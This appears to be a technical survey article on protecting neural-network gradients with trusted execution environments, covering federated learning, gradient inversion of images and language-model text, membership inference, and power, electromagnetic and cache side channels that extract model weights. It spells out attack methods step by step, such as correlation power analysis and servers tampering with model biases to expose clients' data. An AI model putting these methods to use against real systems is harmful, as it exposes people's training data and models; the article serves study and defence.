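# Hardware side channels and the use of trusted execution environments to protect machine-learning gradients

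## Gradients, side channels and trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data other software, including the operating system, cannot read directly. Researchers have proposed using TEEs to compute the gradients of neural networks, the derivatives used to adjust a model during training. Gradients are sensitive because they contain information about the data used to compute them, sometimes enough to reconstruct a training image, and because an attacker can use them to alter an input so that the model misclassifies it. The main threat to this protection is side channels, which are unintended physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal information about its data.

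### Backpropagation and the two gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. In the notation that Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues (2022) use in *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, layer k computes

Zₖ = Wₖ Aₖ₋₁ and Aₖ = fₖ(Zₖ)

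where A₀ is the input X and the output of the last layer, n, is the prediction Ŷ. A loss function L measures how far the prediction lies from the correct answer Y. Training computes the derivative of L with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: the new W is W − λ ∂L/∂W, where λ is the learning rate.

Backpropagation is the algorithm that finds these derivatives. It relies on the chain rule of calculus, by which the derivative of a chain of functions is the product of the derivatives of its links, and it works backwards from the loss. Write δₖ for the derivative of L with respect to Zₖ. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss and a batch of m examples, δₙ is the prediction error, (Ŷ − Y)/m. Each earlier layer then follows from the one after it:

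δₖ = (Wₖ₊₁ᵀ δₖ₊₁) ∗ fₖ′(Zₖ)

∂L/∂Wₖ = δₖ Aₖ₋₁ᵀ

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Convolutional layers, common in image models, follow the same scheme with a convolution in place of the matrix product. A designer of protections can use the formulas to identify which values to hide. An attacker who holds δₖ and Aₖ₋₁ can compute the gradient of layer k without seeing it, so gradient leakage means the disclosure of a gradient or of enough values to compute it.

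The parameter gradient is ∂L/∂Wₖ. Carrying the recursion one step past the first layer gives the input gradient, ∂L/∂X = W₁ᵀ δ₁, which measures how the loss would change if the input changed and the weights stayed fixed.

A network with a single weight shows the difference between the parameter gradient and the input gradient. Let the weight be 3, the input 2 and the correct answer 5, with half the squared error as the loss. The prediction is 6, so δ, the prediction minus the correct answer, is 1. The parameter gradient is δ times the input, which is 2, and the input gradient is δ times the weight, which is 3. A trainer with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the weight to 2.8, and the prediction improves to 5.6. An attacker who cannot change the weight raises the input to 2.3, and the prediction worsens to 6.9. The parameter gradient can reveal training data because it is a multiple of the input.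 Anyone who holds the weights can compute the input gradient for any input, since it is a multiple of the weight.

An attacker can use the parameter gradient to reconstruct training examples, which is called gradient inversion. The input gradient helps an attacker compute adversarial examples, which are inputs that the model misclassifies because of changes a person may not notice. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, distinguish earlier TEE designs, which hid the parameter gradient to protect private data, from their own design, Pelta, which hides the input gradient to protect the model's users. Their example of the harm is a sticker on a road sign that makes a vehicle's classifier misread the sign.

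### One round of federated learning

Most work on hiding gradients concerns federated learning, in which clients keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. Google first developed federated learning for word prediction on Gboard, its phone keyboard.

A round begins when the server picks some clients and sends them the current model with instructions for training. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a few steps and returns an update. The server averages the updates into a new global model for the next round. In some systems clients send gradients and in others they send changed weights, but researchers often call both "gradients". This loose usage matters little because the change in the weights after one step of plain gradient descent is the gradient times −λ, where λ is the learning rate, and after several steps it is a sum of such terms.

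An attacker can therefore look for parameter gradients on the server or on a client. The server's operator receives every client's update. On the client, malware with full privileges can read the gradients from memory before they leave the device, which is the case Ait Messaoud and colleagues address. The client itself may also be the attacker, since it holds a working copy of the model and can use the input gradient to search for adversarial examples that will fool everyone else's copies. Both client-side designs assume an "honest-but-curious" attacker, who follows the protocol but inspects everything they can access.

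### Side channels

An electricity meter on the outside of a house is an everyday example of a side channel. It is there for billing, but someone who reads it every few minutes can tell when the residents get up, cook and go on holiday.

Computers leak information in comparable ways. A timing channel arises when a program takes longer on some values than on others, for example because it skips multiplications by zero. A cache channel uses the small, fast memory that programs on one processor share. The attacker fills this memory with their own data, lets the victim program run, then times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts the victim displaced. In a memory-access channel, the attacker learns which addresses a program accesses and in what order. An operating system can do this by making blocks of memory (pages) inaccessible and recording which ones the program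 then tries to use, even if their contents are encrypted. Power consumption also varies with the data because transistors draw current when they switch, and these currents emit electromagnetic radiation that an antenna near the chip can record.

An attacker can observe timing, cache activity and memory accesses with software alone, sometimes as another customer on the same cloud machine. Measuring power use or electromagnetic emissions usually requires equipment near the device, although some processors also let software read their power use.

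### What a TEE does

Disk and network encryption protect data in storage and in transit. To compute on the data, an ordinary machine decrypts it into memory, where the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the administrator can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent them from reading the data while it is being processed.

A trusted execution environment protects a program partly by isolating it. In Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the protected program or region is called an enclave, and the processor blocks outside software, whatever its privilege level, from reading or writing the enclave's memory. Other programs can enter the enclave only through a dedicated instruction that performs several checks.

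Isolation within the chip does not cover the memory modules beside it, so the processor encrypts whatever it writes there. Intel's chips generate a new random key at every power cycle and keep it inside the processor. TEEs are fast because the computation itself runs on unencrypted values. *MammothDP* (2026), a paper on training decision trees privately, cites this as the advantage of TEEs over cryptographic methods. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of computing on encrypted or secret-shared data at two to four orders of magnitude.

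Remote attestation lets a distant party check which code runs in a TEE by means of a signed hardware report. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) describe the SGX version in *OLIVE*, their design for combining clients' gradients inside an enclave. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the enclave's initial contents and signs it. The client checks the signature with the help of an Intel service and compares the hash with that of the code it expects. The client and enclave also agree on an encryption key during this exchange, and the client sends its gradient only after these steps. A valid report shows which program is running but does not show that the program is free of leaks.

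### The products compared

TEE products differ mostly in where they place the boundary between trusted and untrusted code. SGX protects part of one program, so developers must split their application into trusted and untrusted components, and Intel advises them to keep the trusted one small. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes SGX's slow adoption to complex development, limited software compatibility and performance overheads. Arm TrustZone, common in phones and small devices, divides the whole processor into a normal world, where Android might run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. (The word "enclave" here covers the secure world too.) TrustZone has no built-in remote attestation, so designers must add it through extra software or a separate security chip.

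AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which runs existing software unchanged. However, everything inside the machine, including its operating system, must be trusted, and a flaw in any of it can expose the gradients. Arm has a similar design, CCA, which no cloud offered in production in early 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026).

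*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's confidential GPUs cannot work alone because they extend a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Data are encrypted as they cross the link between processor and GPU, then stored unencrypted in GPU memory behind a hardware firewall that keeps the host out. Gu and colleagues could test only one H100 GPU at a time because their machine did not support more in confidential mode. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now describes a single protected domain of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 processors.

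| Product | What it isolates | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | An enclave within one program | Up to 512 GB per processor socket, depending on the model; at most 256 MB on older Xeons |
| Arm TrustZone | A secure world beside the normal operating system | 3–5 MB according to Ait Messaoud and colleagues; up to 30 MB according to Queyrut and colleagues |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The virtual machine's own memory; 64 GB in the tests by Gu and colleagues |
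| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The virtual machine's own memory |
| Nvidia confidential GPUs | GPU memory and execution, joined to a confidential virtual machine | 80 GB on an H100; 288 GB on a Rubin GPU |

The SGX figures come from a support article that Intel reviewed in June 2026, and the Rubin figure comes from Nvidia specifications reproduced by the computing provider Spheron. Memory limits how much of a model fits inside a trusted execution environment. Queyrut and colleagues, who worked with TrustZone, had to choose a few layers to protect because modern image models often exceed 500 MB. Kato and colleagues worked with about 96 MB of usable SGX memory, a limit that no longer applies to new servers. Older papers can therefore understate how much memory server enclaves have today, but memory is still a real constraint on phones and small devices.

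Intel expanded SGX's protected memory by dropping the tree of hashes that earlier chips used to detect tampering with the encrypted contents. Newer chips rely on AES-XTS, an encryption mode that Intel concedes offers no integrity or replay protection against an attacker with physical access to the machine. AMD's SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from overwriting a guest's encrypted memory, which the first generation of SEV did not do.

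### Three meanings of "masking"

The word "masking" has three unrelated uses in this literature, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a design protects.

Gradient masking makes gradients unavailable or useless to an attacker, through hardware or model design, but does not necessarily make the model robust. Queyrut and colleagues apply the term to Pelta. Putting a layer in a TEE produces gradient masking rather than preventing it.

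Value masking is a side-channel countermeasure from cryptographic engineering. The program splits each intermediate value into random shares and computes on the shares. For example, it might store 7 as 200 and 63, which add up to 7 modulo 256, and draw a new pair next time. A power measurement that depends on only one share carries no information about the 7.

Pairwise masks are used in secure aggregation, a family of protocols that let a server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual ones. Suppose two clients have updates 4 and 9 and agree on the secret number 100. The first adds it and sends 104, the second subtracts it and sends −91, and the server gets the correct total, 13. If the second client disconnects before sending, the 100 stays in the sum and the protocol needs a way to remove it. This fragility is one reason Kato and colleagues prefer a TEE, where the server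 can add up the unmasked updates without its operator seeing them.

### Where the stated protection ends

Intel's overview of SGX says the technology is "not designed to handle side channel attacks" and leaves it to developers to build enclaves that withstand them. AMD takes a similar view of SEV-SNP in *SNPeek* (2026), a bulletin on a research toolkit of the same name for measuring leakage from confidential virtual machines. The bulletin describes all the demonstrated side channels as known and outside the product's threat model. It recommends programs whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets, but also lists features of the newer Zen 5 processors that address two of the leaks.

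Designers of gradient protections have also often excluded side channels from their threat models. Queyrut and colleagues, for example, assume an "impregnable" enclave and declare side channels out of scope. This is a reasonable way to study one problem at a time, but when such a design runs on a processor whose maker excludes side channels too, nobody takes responsibility for defending against them.

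It remains to be shown whether a TEE hides gradients from an attacker who watches timing, memory traffic or power. Even if it does, hiding them may not achieve what the defender wants. Hiding the parameter gradient largely serves the defender's aim, because inversion needs that gradient or something near it, although clients' updates still have to leave their devices and the finished model still reflects the data. Hiding the input gradient does not change which inputs the model gets wrong, and Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that Pelta offers no defence against black-box attacks, which use only the model's answers.

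## Finding where gradients can be read and what they reveal

Protecting gradients first requires working out who could read them or calculate them from other values. The harm depends on what the gradients reveal, and for some networks an attacker can use them to recover training examples exactly.

### Four routes to a gradient

An attacker may read the gradient directly, either in the client's memory or on its way to the server. Ait Messaoud and colleagues warn of memory scrapers, malicious programs that search an infected device's memory. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) considers an attacker who intercepts traffic between client and server. Network encryption stops this interception but does not protect against malware on the device.

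An attacker who sees a layer's weights before and after a training step can calculate the gradient by subtraction. Write dW for ∂L/∂W and number the training steps by t. Rearranging the update rule of plain gradient descent then gives

dW = (Wₜ − Wₜ₊₁) / λ

In the earlier one-weight example, the weight fell from 3 to 2.8 at a learning rate of 0.1, so the parameter gradient was (3 − 2.8) / 0.1 = 2. Ait Messaoud and colleagues print the two weights in the opposite order, which contradicts their update rule and reverses the gradient's sign. An attacker who does not know the learning rate still learns the gradient up to a constant factor. Optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step separately, so the difference between the weights is no longer a simple multiple of the gradient.

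Clients often take several training steps before they report to the server. To estimate the gradient in that case, *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the total change in the weights by −λT, where λ is the learning rate and T is the number of local epochs (passes over the client's data). This gives only an approximate, average gradient, because the weights change between steps.

An attacker can also rebuild a layer's gradient from its input Aₖ₋₁ and its error term δₖ, using the backpropagation formulas. Encrypting only the finished gradient therefore protects very little if these two values stay in ordinary memory. The training data need protection too, since an attacker whose malware can read the photographs on a phone doesn't need to reconstruct them from gradients. For this reason, Ait Messaoud and colleagues keep the data in TrustZone's secure storage.

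An attacker with a copy of the weights can compute the input gradient for any input and the parameter gradient for any record they already hold. They cannot compute the parameter gradient for someone else's unknown data from the weights alone, because the computation also requires the data. A federated client receives the weights legitimately, while an outsider might recover them through a side channel.

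### Who can use each route

The table shows what each attacker can do when neither the clients nor the server use a TEE.

| Attacker | Read the gradient | Subtract successive weights | Rebuild from layer input and error term | Compute from a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's compromised operating system | Yes, before it leaves the device | Yes, after every local step | Yes | Yes |
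| Aggregation server | Yes, for each client | Yes, if clients return weights | No, these values stay on the client | Yes |
| Another federated client | No | Yes, but only for all clients combined | No | Yes |
| Co-tenant on the same machine | Only through a side channel or a flaw in isolation | Only through a side channel or a flaw in isolation | Only through a side channel or a flaw in isolation | Only after recovering the weights |
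| Remote user of the finished model | No | Only if the operator publishes successive versions | No | Only if the weights are public or stolen |
| Someone with physical access | Possibly, from memory or from power and electromagnetic measurements | Possibly, from two readings of the weights | Possibly, from memory | Yes, if they can recover the weights |

The aggregation server has the easiest access to gradients because clients send it their updates, unless they use secure aggregation to reveal only the sum. A dishonest operator can exploit this access, but Gong and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains the server's state, even through a temporary breach, can run the same attacks. Another client can subtract two successive global models without any breach, although the result mixes every participant's update.

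A co-tenant, another customer on the same cloud machine, normally cannot read the victim's memory and has to use side channels such as the cache. A remote user typically sees only the model's answers but can still estimate an input gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect. In the one-weight example, raising the input from 2 to 2.01 raises the loss from 0.5 to about 0.53, so the input gradient is about 3. Someone with physical access can attach measuring equipment and, on a phone or small board, may also control the operating system. Ait Messaoud and colleagues assume an attacker who can do both.

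### Inverting a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, every neuron (one output of the layer) depends on every input. When the batch contains one example, a single division recovers that input from the gradient. Let a neuron compute z = w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds the neuron's weights and b is its bias, an adjustable number added to the weighted sum. As before, δ is ∂L/∂z and the weight gradient is δ times the input. The bias gradient is δ itself, because a small change in the bias changes z by the same amount:

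∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ

and, as long as δ is not zero,

x = (∂L/∂w) / (∂L/∂b)

If x = (3, −1) and δ = 0.2, the weight gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (3, −1), the exact input. An attacker can also divide the changes in the weights and bias after one step without knowing the learning rate, because it cancels. Removing the bias would hide only the scale of the input, because (0.6, −0.2) is still a multiple of (3, −1).

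A second example in the batch, x = (1, 4) with δ = 0.1, contributes (0.1, 0.4) to the weight gradient and 0.1 to the bias gradient. The totals are then (0.7, 0.2) and 0.3, and their quotient is (2.33, 0.67). This is a mean of the two examples, weighted 0.2/0.3 on the first and 0.1/0.3 on the second, so it matches neither. Averaging the loss over the batch would halve both totals and leave the quotient unchanged.

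Bouros and Liavas (2026) show in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the weights in this mean always add up to one, however large the batch. Some weights can be negative, since δ can have either sign. If the second δ were −0.1, the quotient would be (5, −6), which lies well outside the range of the two inputs. An attacker can often recognise such a mixture because it contains impossible values, such as a pixel darker than black.

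Most image models begin with convolutional layers, whose input cannot be recovered directly by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, start at the first fully connected layer after them. The division gives that layer's input, and multiplying its bias gradient by its transposed weights gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that input. They carry this derivative back through the activation function and combine it with the known gradient of the convolutional weights to get equations for the convolutional layer's input. They repeat the process until they reach the image. Their attacker only observes the updates but knows the model's architecture and initial weights.

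### Separating the examples in a batch

Real batches contain many examples, so an attacker has to undo the mixing. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the first general method, gradient matching, in 2019. The attacker starts with random inputs and labels, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them repeatedly to bring that gradient closer to the observed one. In symbols, the attacker looks for the x and y that minimise

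‖∇L(x, y) − g‖²

where g is the observed gradient. According to Eltaras and colleagues, this worked for up to eight small images on simple networks with smooth activation functions. Geiping and colleagues extended it in 2020 to as many as a hundred small images by comparing only the gradients' directions and favouring smooth pictures. Gradient matching can also fail on a small model. Ait Messaoud and colleagues could not obtain a clear image from AlexNet, an eight-layer image model, even when they left it unprotected.

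Bouros and Liavas make the search easier by using the quotients from the fully connected layer. Each neuron's quotient is a different mixture of the same inputs, so together the quotients confine the batch to a small region of the space of possible images. For eight colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this reduces the number of unknowns from 24,576 to 56. The method needs at least as many usable neurons as there are examples in the batch, and it improved on earlier attacks only in certain settings. The attacker does not need to know the exact batch size, and can usually read it from a gradient without noise.

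A more powerful approach recovers examples one after another. It relies on ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for every negative value. A neuron whose value is negative for an example contributes nothing to that example's gradient, so if a neuron is active for only one example in the batch, its quotient equals that example. Earlier attacks stopped after recovering these examples. They could never recover an example that lay in the middle of the others, because no neuron can be active for it alone.

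Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, remove this limit by subtracting each recovered example's contribution from the gradient. Suppose the neuron in the worked example is active for both inputs, while a second neuron is active only for (1, 4), so the attacker can recover that input from the second neuron's gradient. The attacker then runs (1, 4) through their own copy of the model and finds its δ at the first neuron, 0.1. Subtracting (0.1, 0.4) and 0.1 from the first neuron's totals leaves (0.6, −0.2) and 0.2, and dividing the former by the latter gives the other input, (3, −1). Each subtraction can isolate further examples, and the process continues until no neuron has exactly one unrecovered example.

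The attacker also needs the example's label to compute the contribution. They try every possible label and keep the one whose predicted bias gradient matches the observed one. The same test distinguishes a real example from a mixture, since no label makes a mixture fit. Subtracting a false example would corrupt every later step.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack with a passive (honest-but-curious) server. The client sent the gradient of one batch from one round, a setup called FedSGD. The table shows the average share of the batch that the attacker recovered.

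| Data set | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
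| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's main figure of 94–100% for batches of up to 128 therefore holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for the other six data sets. The result is still a large advance over earlier single-round attacks that isolated examples, which recovered about half of a batch of 100 even when the server tampered with the model.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The network had only two layers, with 1,000 ReLU neurons in the first, and its weights were random, as they are before training begins. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than most training uses and keeps rounding errors small through many subtractions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers and several local steps to future work. A batch of 128 is therefore no protection in itself, but an observer may not be able to recover 95%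 of the images from every model.

The risk also varies within a batch. Neurons that are active for only a few examples tend to respond to unusual ones, such as very dark photographs, so the attack recovers those examples first. In one batch of 256, it removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images over five passes, then stalled at a total of 61. An average recovery rate can therefore understate the risk to people whose data are atypical.

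### Servers that tamper with the model

An active server changes the model it sends out so that the clients' gradients reveal more. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjust the first layer's biases to control how many examples activate each neuron. Without any sample of similar data, this raised recovery on ImageNet to 98% for batches of 300 images. With one such sample to calibrate the biases, the server recovered complete batches of 512 motion-sensor records.

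Gong and colleagues designed ARES for a server that can change weights and biases but cannot add layers, a change clients would be more likely to notice. The server gives every neuron in an existing fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron activates at a different threshold. Comparing neighbouring neurons then isolates the examples that fall between their thresholds. In a convolutional network, this recovers the layer's input rather than the original image. Most images can be described with relatively few frequencies, the principle behind JPEG compression, so ARES searches for the simplest image consistent with the recovered values.

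Gong and colleagues tested ARES on two four-layer networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher is better. On ImageNet with the convolutional network, ARES scored 105 for batches of 32, 91 for 64 and 42 for 256. A score of 42 corresponds to a typical error of about two brightness levels out of 255. The best passive attack in their comparison scored 19 for batches of 64, an error of nearly 29 levels, and produced no recognisable images for batches of 256. ARES also worked after several local epochs, but that test used batches of only eight.

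Errors in reconstructed images are often easy to spot because the images look blurred or mixed, but a wrongly reconstructed row in a table of incomes can look as plausible as a correct one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that certifies its own results. The server again gives all first-layer neurons the same weights and different biases, which divides the data into slices. In the next round, it divides each occupied slice more finely. If the old slice's gradient is a combination of the gradients of its new parts, each occupied part contains exactly one record, with probability one under the paper's assumptions.

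In a test on US census data, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's income records in 11 rounds and certified them in the twelfth. A previous attack needed 20 rounds even when the experimenters gave it the best setting for the data, and about 30% of its reconstructions were false after four rounds. The new attack requires the same client to take part in many rounds. In the main experiments, the client used a three-layer fully connected network and computed a single gradient from its whole data set each time.

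Local training weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When a client with 1,024 records took several training steps per round, Diana and colleagues recovered between about 260 and 860 of those records after 30 rounds, depending on the batch size and the number of local epochs. Local training also produced some false reconstructions, because the changing weights created signals that looked like records.

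Both ARES and the certifying attack assume that clients accept whatever model they receive. A layer whose neurons all have identical weights is unusual, and a client that compared the neurons would find it. This check might miss subtler changes, such as altered biases alone, and it does not protect against a passive server.

### Text models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, reveal their text through the same product of input and error term. Text might seem harder to recover than images if an attacker searches by small adjustments, because the search can end up between two words. Transformers represent each token (a word or part of a word) by an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The first attention layer multiplies these embeddings by tables of weights. Each column of the weight gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings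 in the batch.

*DAGER* (2024) uses this structure to recover text exactly. For example, if each embedding has three numbers and the text has two tokens, all weighted sums of the two embeddings lie in one plane, so any vocabulary entry off that plane cannot have been in the text. The attacker tests the whole vocabulary this way, then uses the second layer to check which sequences of the remaining tokens fit. With three or more independent tokens, the sums would fill the whole space and the test would exclude nothing. Accordingly, *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that the method becomes unreliable when a batch contains many or long texts, and that its exhaustive search becomes computationally demanding.

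Li and Li use the gradient to select likely tokens and assemble them into candidate sentences with a language model. They then look for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one. They tested this on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B with a passive server and, in the main experiments, one gradient per client. They recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, although their method does not guarantee exact recovery.

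Noise defeats the yes-or-no token test because a slightly disturbed embedding no longer lies exactly in the plane. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for embeddings that lie as close to the plane as possible. It also assumes a passive server. On Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, its reconstructions scored above 70% on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the original, under noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001. *DAGER* recovered almost nothing under such noise. Differential privacy relies on noise to limit what an update reveals, but the failure of an older attack does not show that the noise is sufficient.

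Kalikman and colleagues also attacked encoder models. In these models, each token's representation depends on the whole text, so the attacker cannot recover tokens one at a time from left to right. Their attack reached 60% word overlap on batches of 16 texts.

Attackers can also recover training text from gradients when only a small part of a language model is fine-tuned. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains small additional tables. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA gradients that recovered 98–99.8% of tokens in batches of eight texts across five data sets. Recovery fell to 60–66% for batches of 32 and 42–52% for batches of 64, but half the words of a medical note may still be enough to identify the patient and the illness.

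### Inferring membership and properties

A gradient can reveal private information even when nobody can reconstruct a training example from it. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

Ait Messaoud and colleagues describe an attack by a client who already knows some records that were in the training data and some that were not. The client computes the model's gradient for each record and trains a classifier on these gradients to tell the two groups apart. To test a new record, the client computes its gradient and runs the classifier on it. The attack requires the model's weights and the record in question, but not the gradient that the record's owner produced during training. Hiding gradients while they are in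 use therefore does not prevent the attack if the attacker can obtain the model.

The attack achieved an AUC of 0.95 on LeNet-5, a five-layer image model, and 0.79 on AlexNet, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

Property inference determines whether training data have a characteristic that the model was not necessarily meant to learn, such as the gender of the people in a set of photographs. The attacker computes gradients for their own batches with and without the property and trains a classifier on them. They then subtract successive global models to get a combined gradient, which they give to the classifier. Ait Messaoud and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.99 with LeNet-5 on a set of face photographs. The attacker needs several rounds to collect gradients but can do so as an ordinary participant, since every client receives the global model. A TEE on the victim's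 device can block this attack only if the weights also stay hidden on every other client's device.

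## Testing unprotected hardware for leaks of model internals

Someone who takes no part in federated training does not receive the model's weights, but may be able to recover them from the hardware that runs the model and then use them to compute gradients. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on chips ranging from microcontrollers to server processors, nearly always during inference, when a trained model makes predictions.

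### Architecture

The attacker usually begins with the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) surveyed physical side-channel attacks in *SoK* and found that every method for extracting weights either recovers the architecture first or assumes the attacker knows it.

A recording of a simple chip's electromagnetic emissions reveals much of the architecture of the neural network running on it. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, studied small fully connected networks on an 8-bit microcontroller and a 32-bit Arm chip. Multiplications and activation functions produced different patterns, so the researchers could count the neurons by eye. The running time identified the activation function. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, while softmax, which turns the last layer's scores into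 probabilities, took about 814. Sigmoid and tanh had similar averages, 189 and 185 microseconds, but their times varied with the input in different ways.

The boundaries between layers were harder to see because each layer repeats the same operations. Batina and colleagues tried to recover a neuron's weights twice, first assuming it received the current layer's inputs, then assuming it received the outputs of the neurons before it. The correct assumption gave the better statistical match.

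An attacker who shares a machine with the victim can use cache timing to recover a model's architecture. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack, Cache Telepathy, that did this. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) points out that Cache Telepathy depends on particular machine-learning libraries.

### Weights

Correlation analysis recovers weights one at a time. It comes from attacks on the secret keys of smart cards and similar devices. A neuron computes its weighted sum in multiply-and-accumulate steps: the chip multiplies one input by one weight and adds the product to a running total. On many chips, the power use and emissions vary with the number of ones in the binary form of the value being handled, which is its Hamming weight. Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, describe the attack in five steps:

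1. Choose many random inputs.
2. For each candidate weight, compute the running total that the chip would hold after the step.
3. Run the network on these inputs and record a side-channel trace, such as the power use over time, for each run.
4. Predict the leakage from each total, for example by counting its ones, and compare the predictions with the traces.
5. Keep the candidate that fits best and use it to compute the running total for the next weight.

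Suppose the secret weight is 3, the running total starts at zero and the attacker tries the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The table shows a noisy reading for each input and the number of ones in the binary result for each of three candidate weights. For example, with the input 5, a weight of 3 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four ones.

| Input | Reading | Ones if the weight is 1 | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if the weight is 5 |
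|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with the readings | | 0.35 | 0.996 | −0.08 |

A weight of 3 clearly fits best among these candidates, but 6 would fit equally well because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The tie disappears if the chip adds the product to a known number other than zero. Starting from 1, the predicted counts are 1, 2, 1 and 3 for a weight of 3, but 3, 3, 5 and 4 for a weight of 6. Once the attacker has the first weight, they can compute the running total for any input, so the next weight is again the only unknown in its step.

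Batina and colleagues used about 1,000 traces to recover a weight on the 8-bit chip and about twice as many on the Arm chip. They tested magnitudes up to 5 in steps of 0.01. Unlike a cryptographic key, a weight is useful to an attacker even if it is only nearly correct. In one test, Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89. But small errors can accumulate, because a wrong weight in one layer leads to wrong predictions for the next. Horváth and colleagues showed in simulations that this makes existing methods inefficient for deep networks.

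GPUs are harder to attack because they run many threads at once and their timing varies. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two small Nvidia boards made for devices such as cameras and drones. The attacker, who knew the architecture and had an identical board for practice, first found when the GPU handled each weight, then applied correlation analysis to the partial sums. The target was EfficientNet-B0, a practical image model, with randomly initialised weights.

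| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time to collect and align traces | 11–12 days | 2 days |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The attack could not recover the second layer on the Orin Nano because the GPU adds four products in a single instruction. An attacker would have to guess four 8-bit weights together, from more than four billion combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero isolates one weight. This worked on a separate fully connected layer whose inputs the attacker controlled, but it is much harder to do deep inside a network. Processing 16 images at once gave little protection, since 500,000 traces were enough, compared with an average of 300,000 for single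 images.

In *Guess My Weight* (October 2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered every bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight from a microcontroller's power use. They first recorded 50,000 power traces of the microcontroller running a network with 500 random sets of weights, and learned how power use varied with the number of 1 bits in the data. They then calculated how well each candidate weight explained new traces from a network with a fixed, unknown weight. To avoid testing all four billion 32-bit values, they searched coarsely between −2 and 2, searched more finely around the six best candidates, and then tested 22,550 exact values. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

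The wrong candidates that were hardest to rule out were the true weight divided by powers of two, for the same reason that 3 and 6 are hard to tell apart. Fillo and colleagues attacked only one weight in the first layer and used the same physical board for learning and for the attack. Their result therefore shows that exact recovery is possible, but it does not show how well the method would work on another board or on deeper layers.

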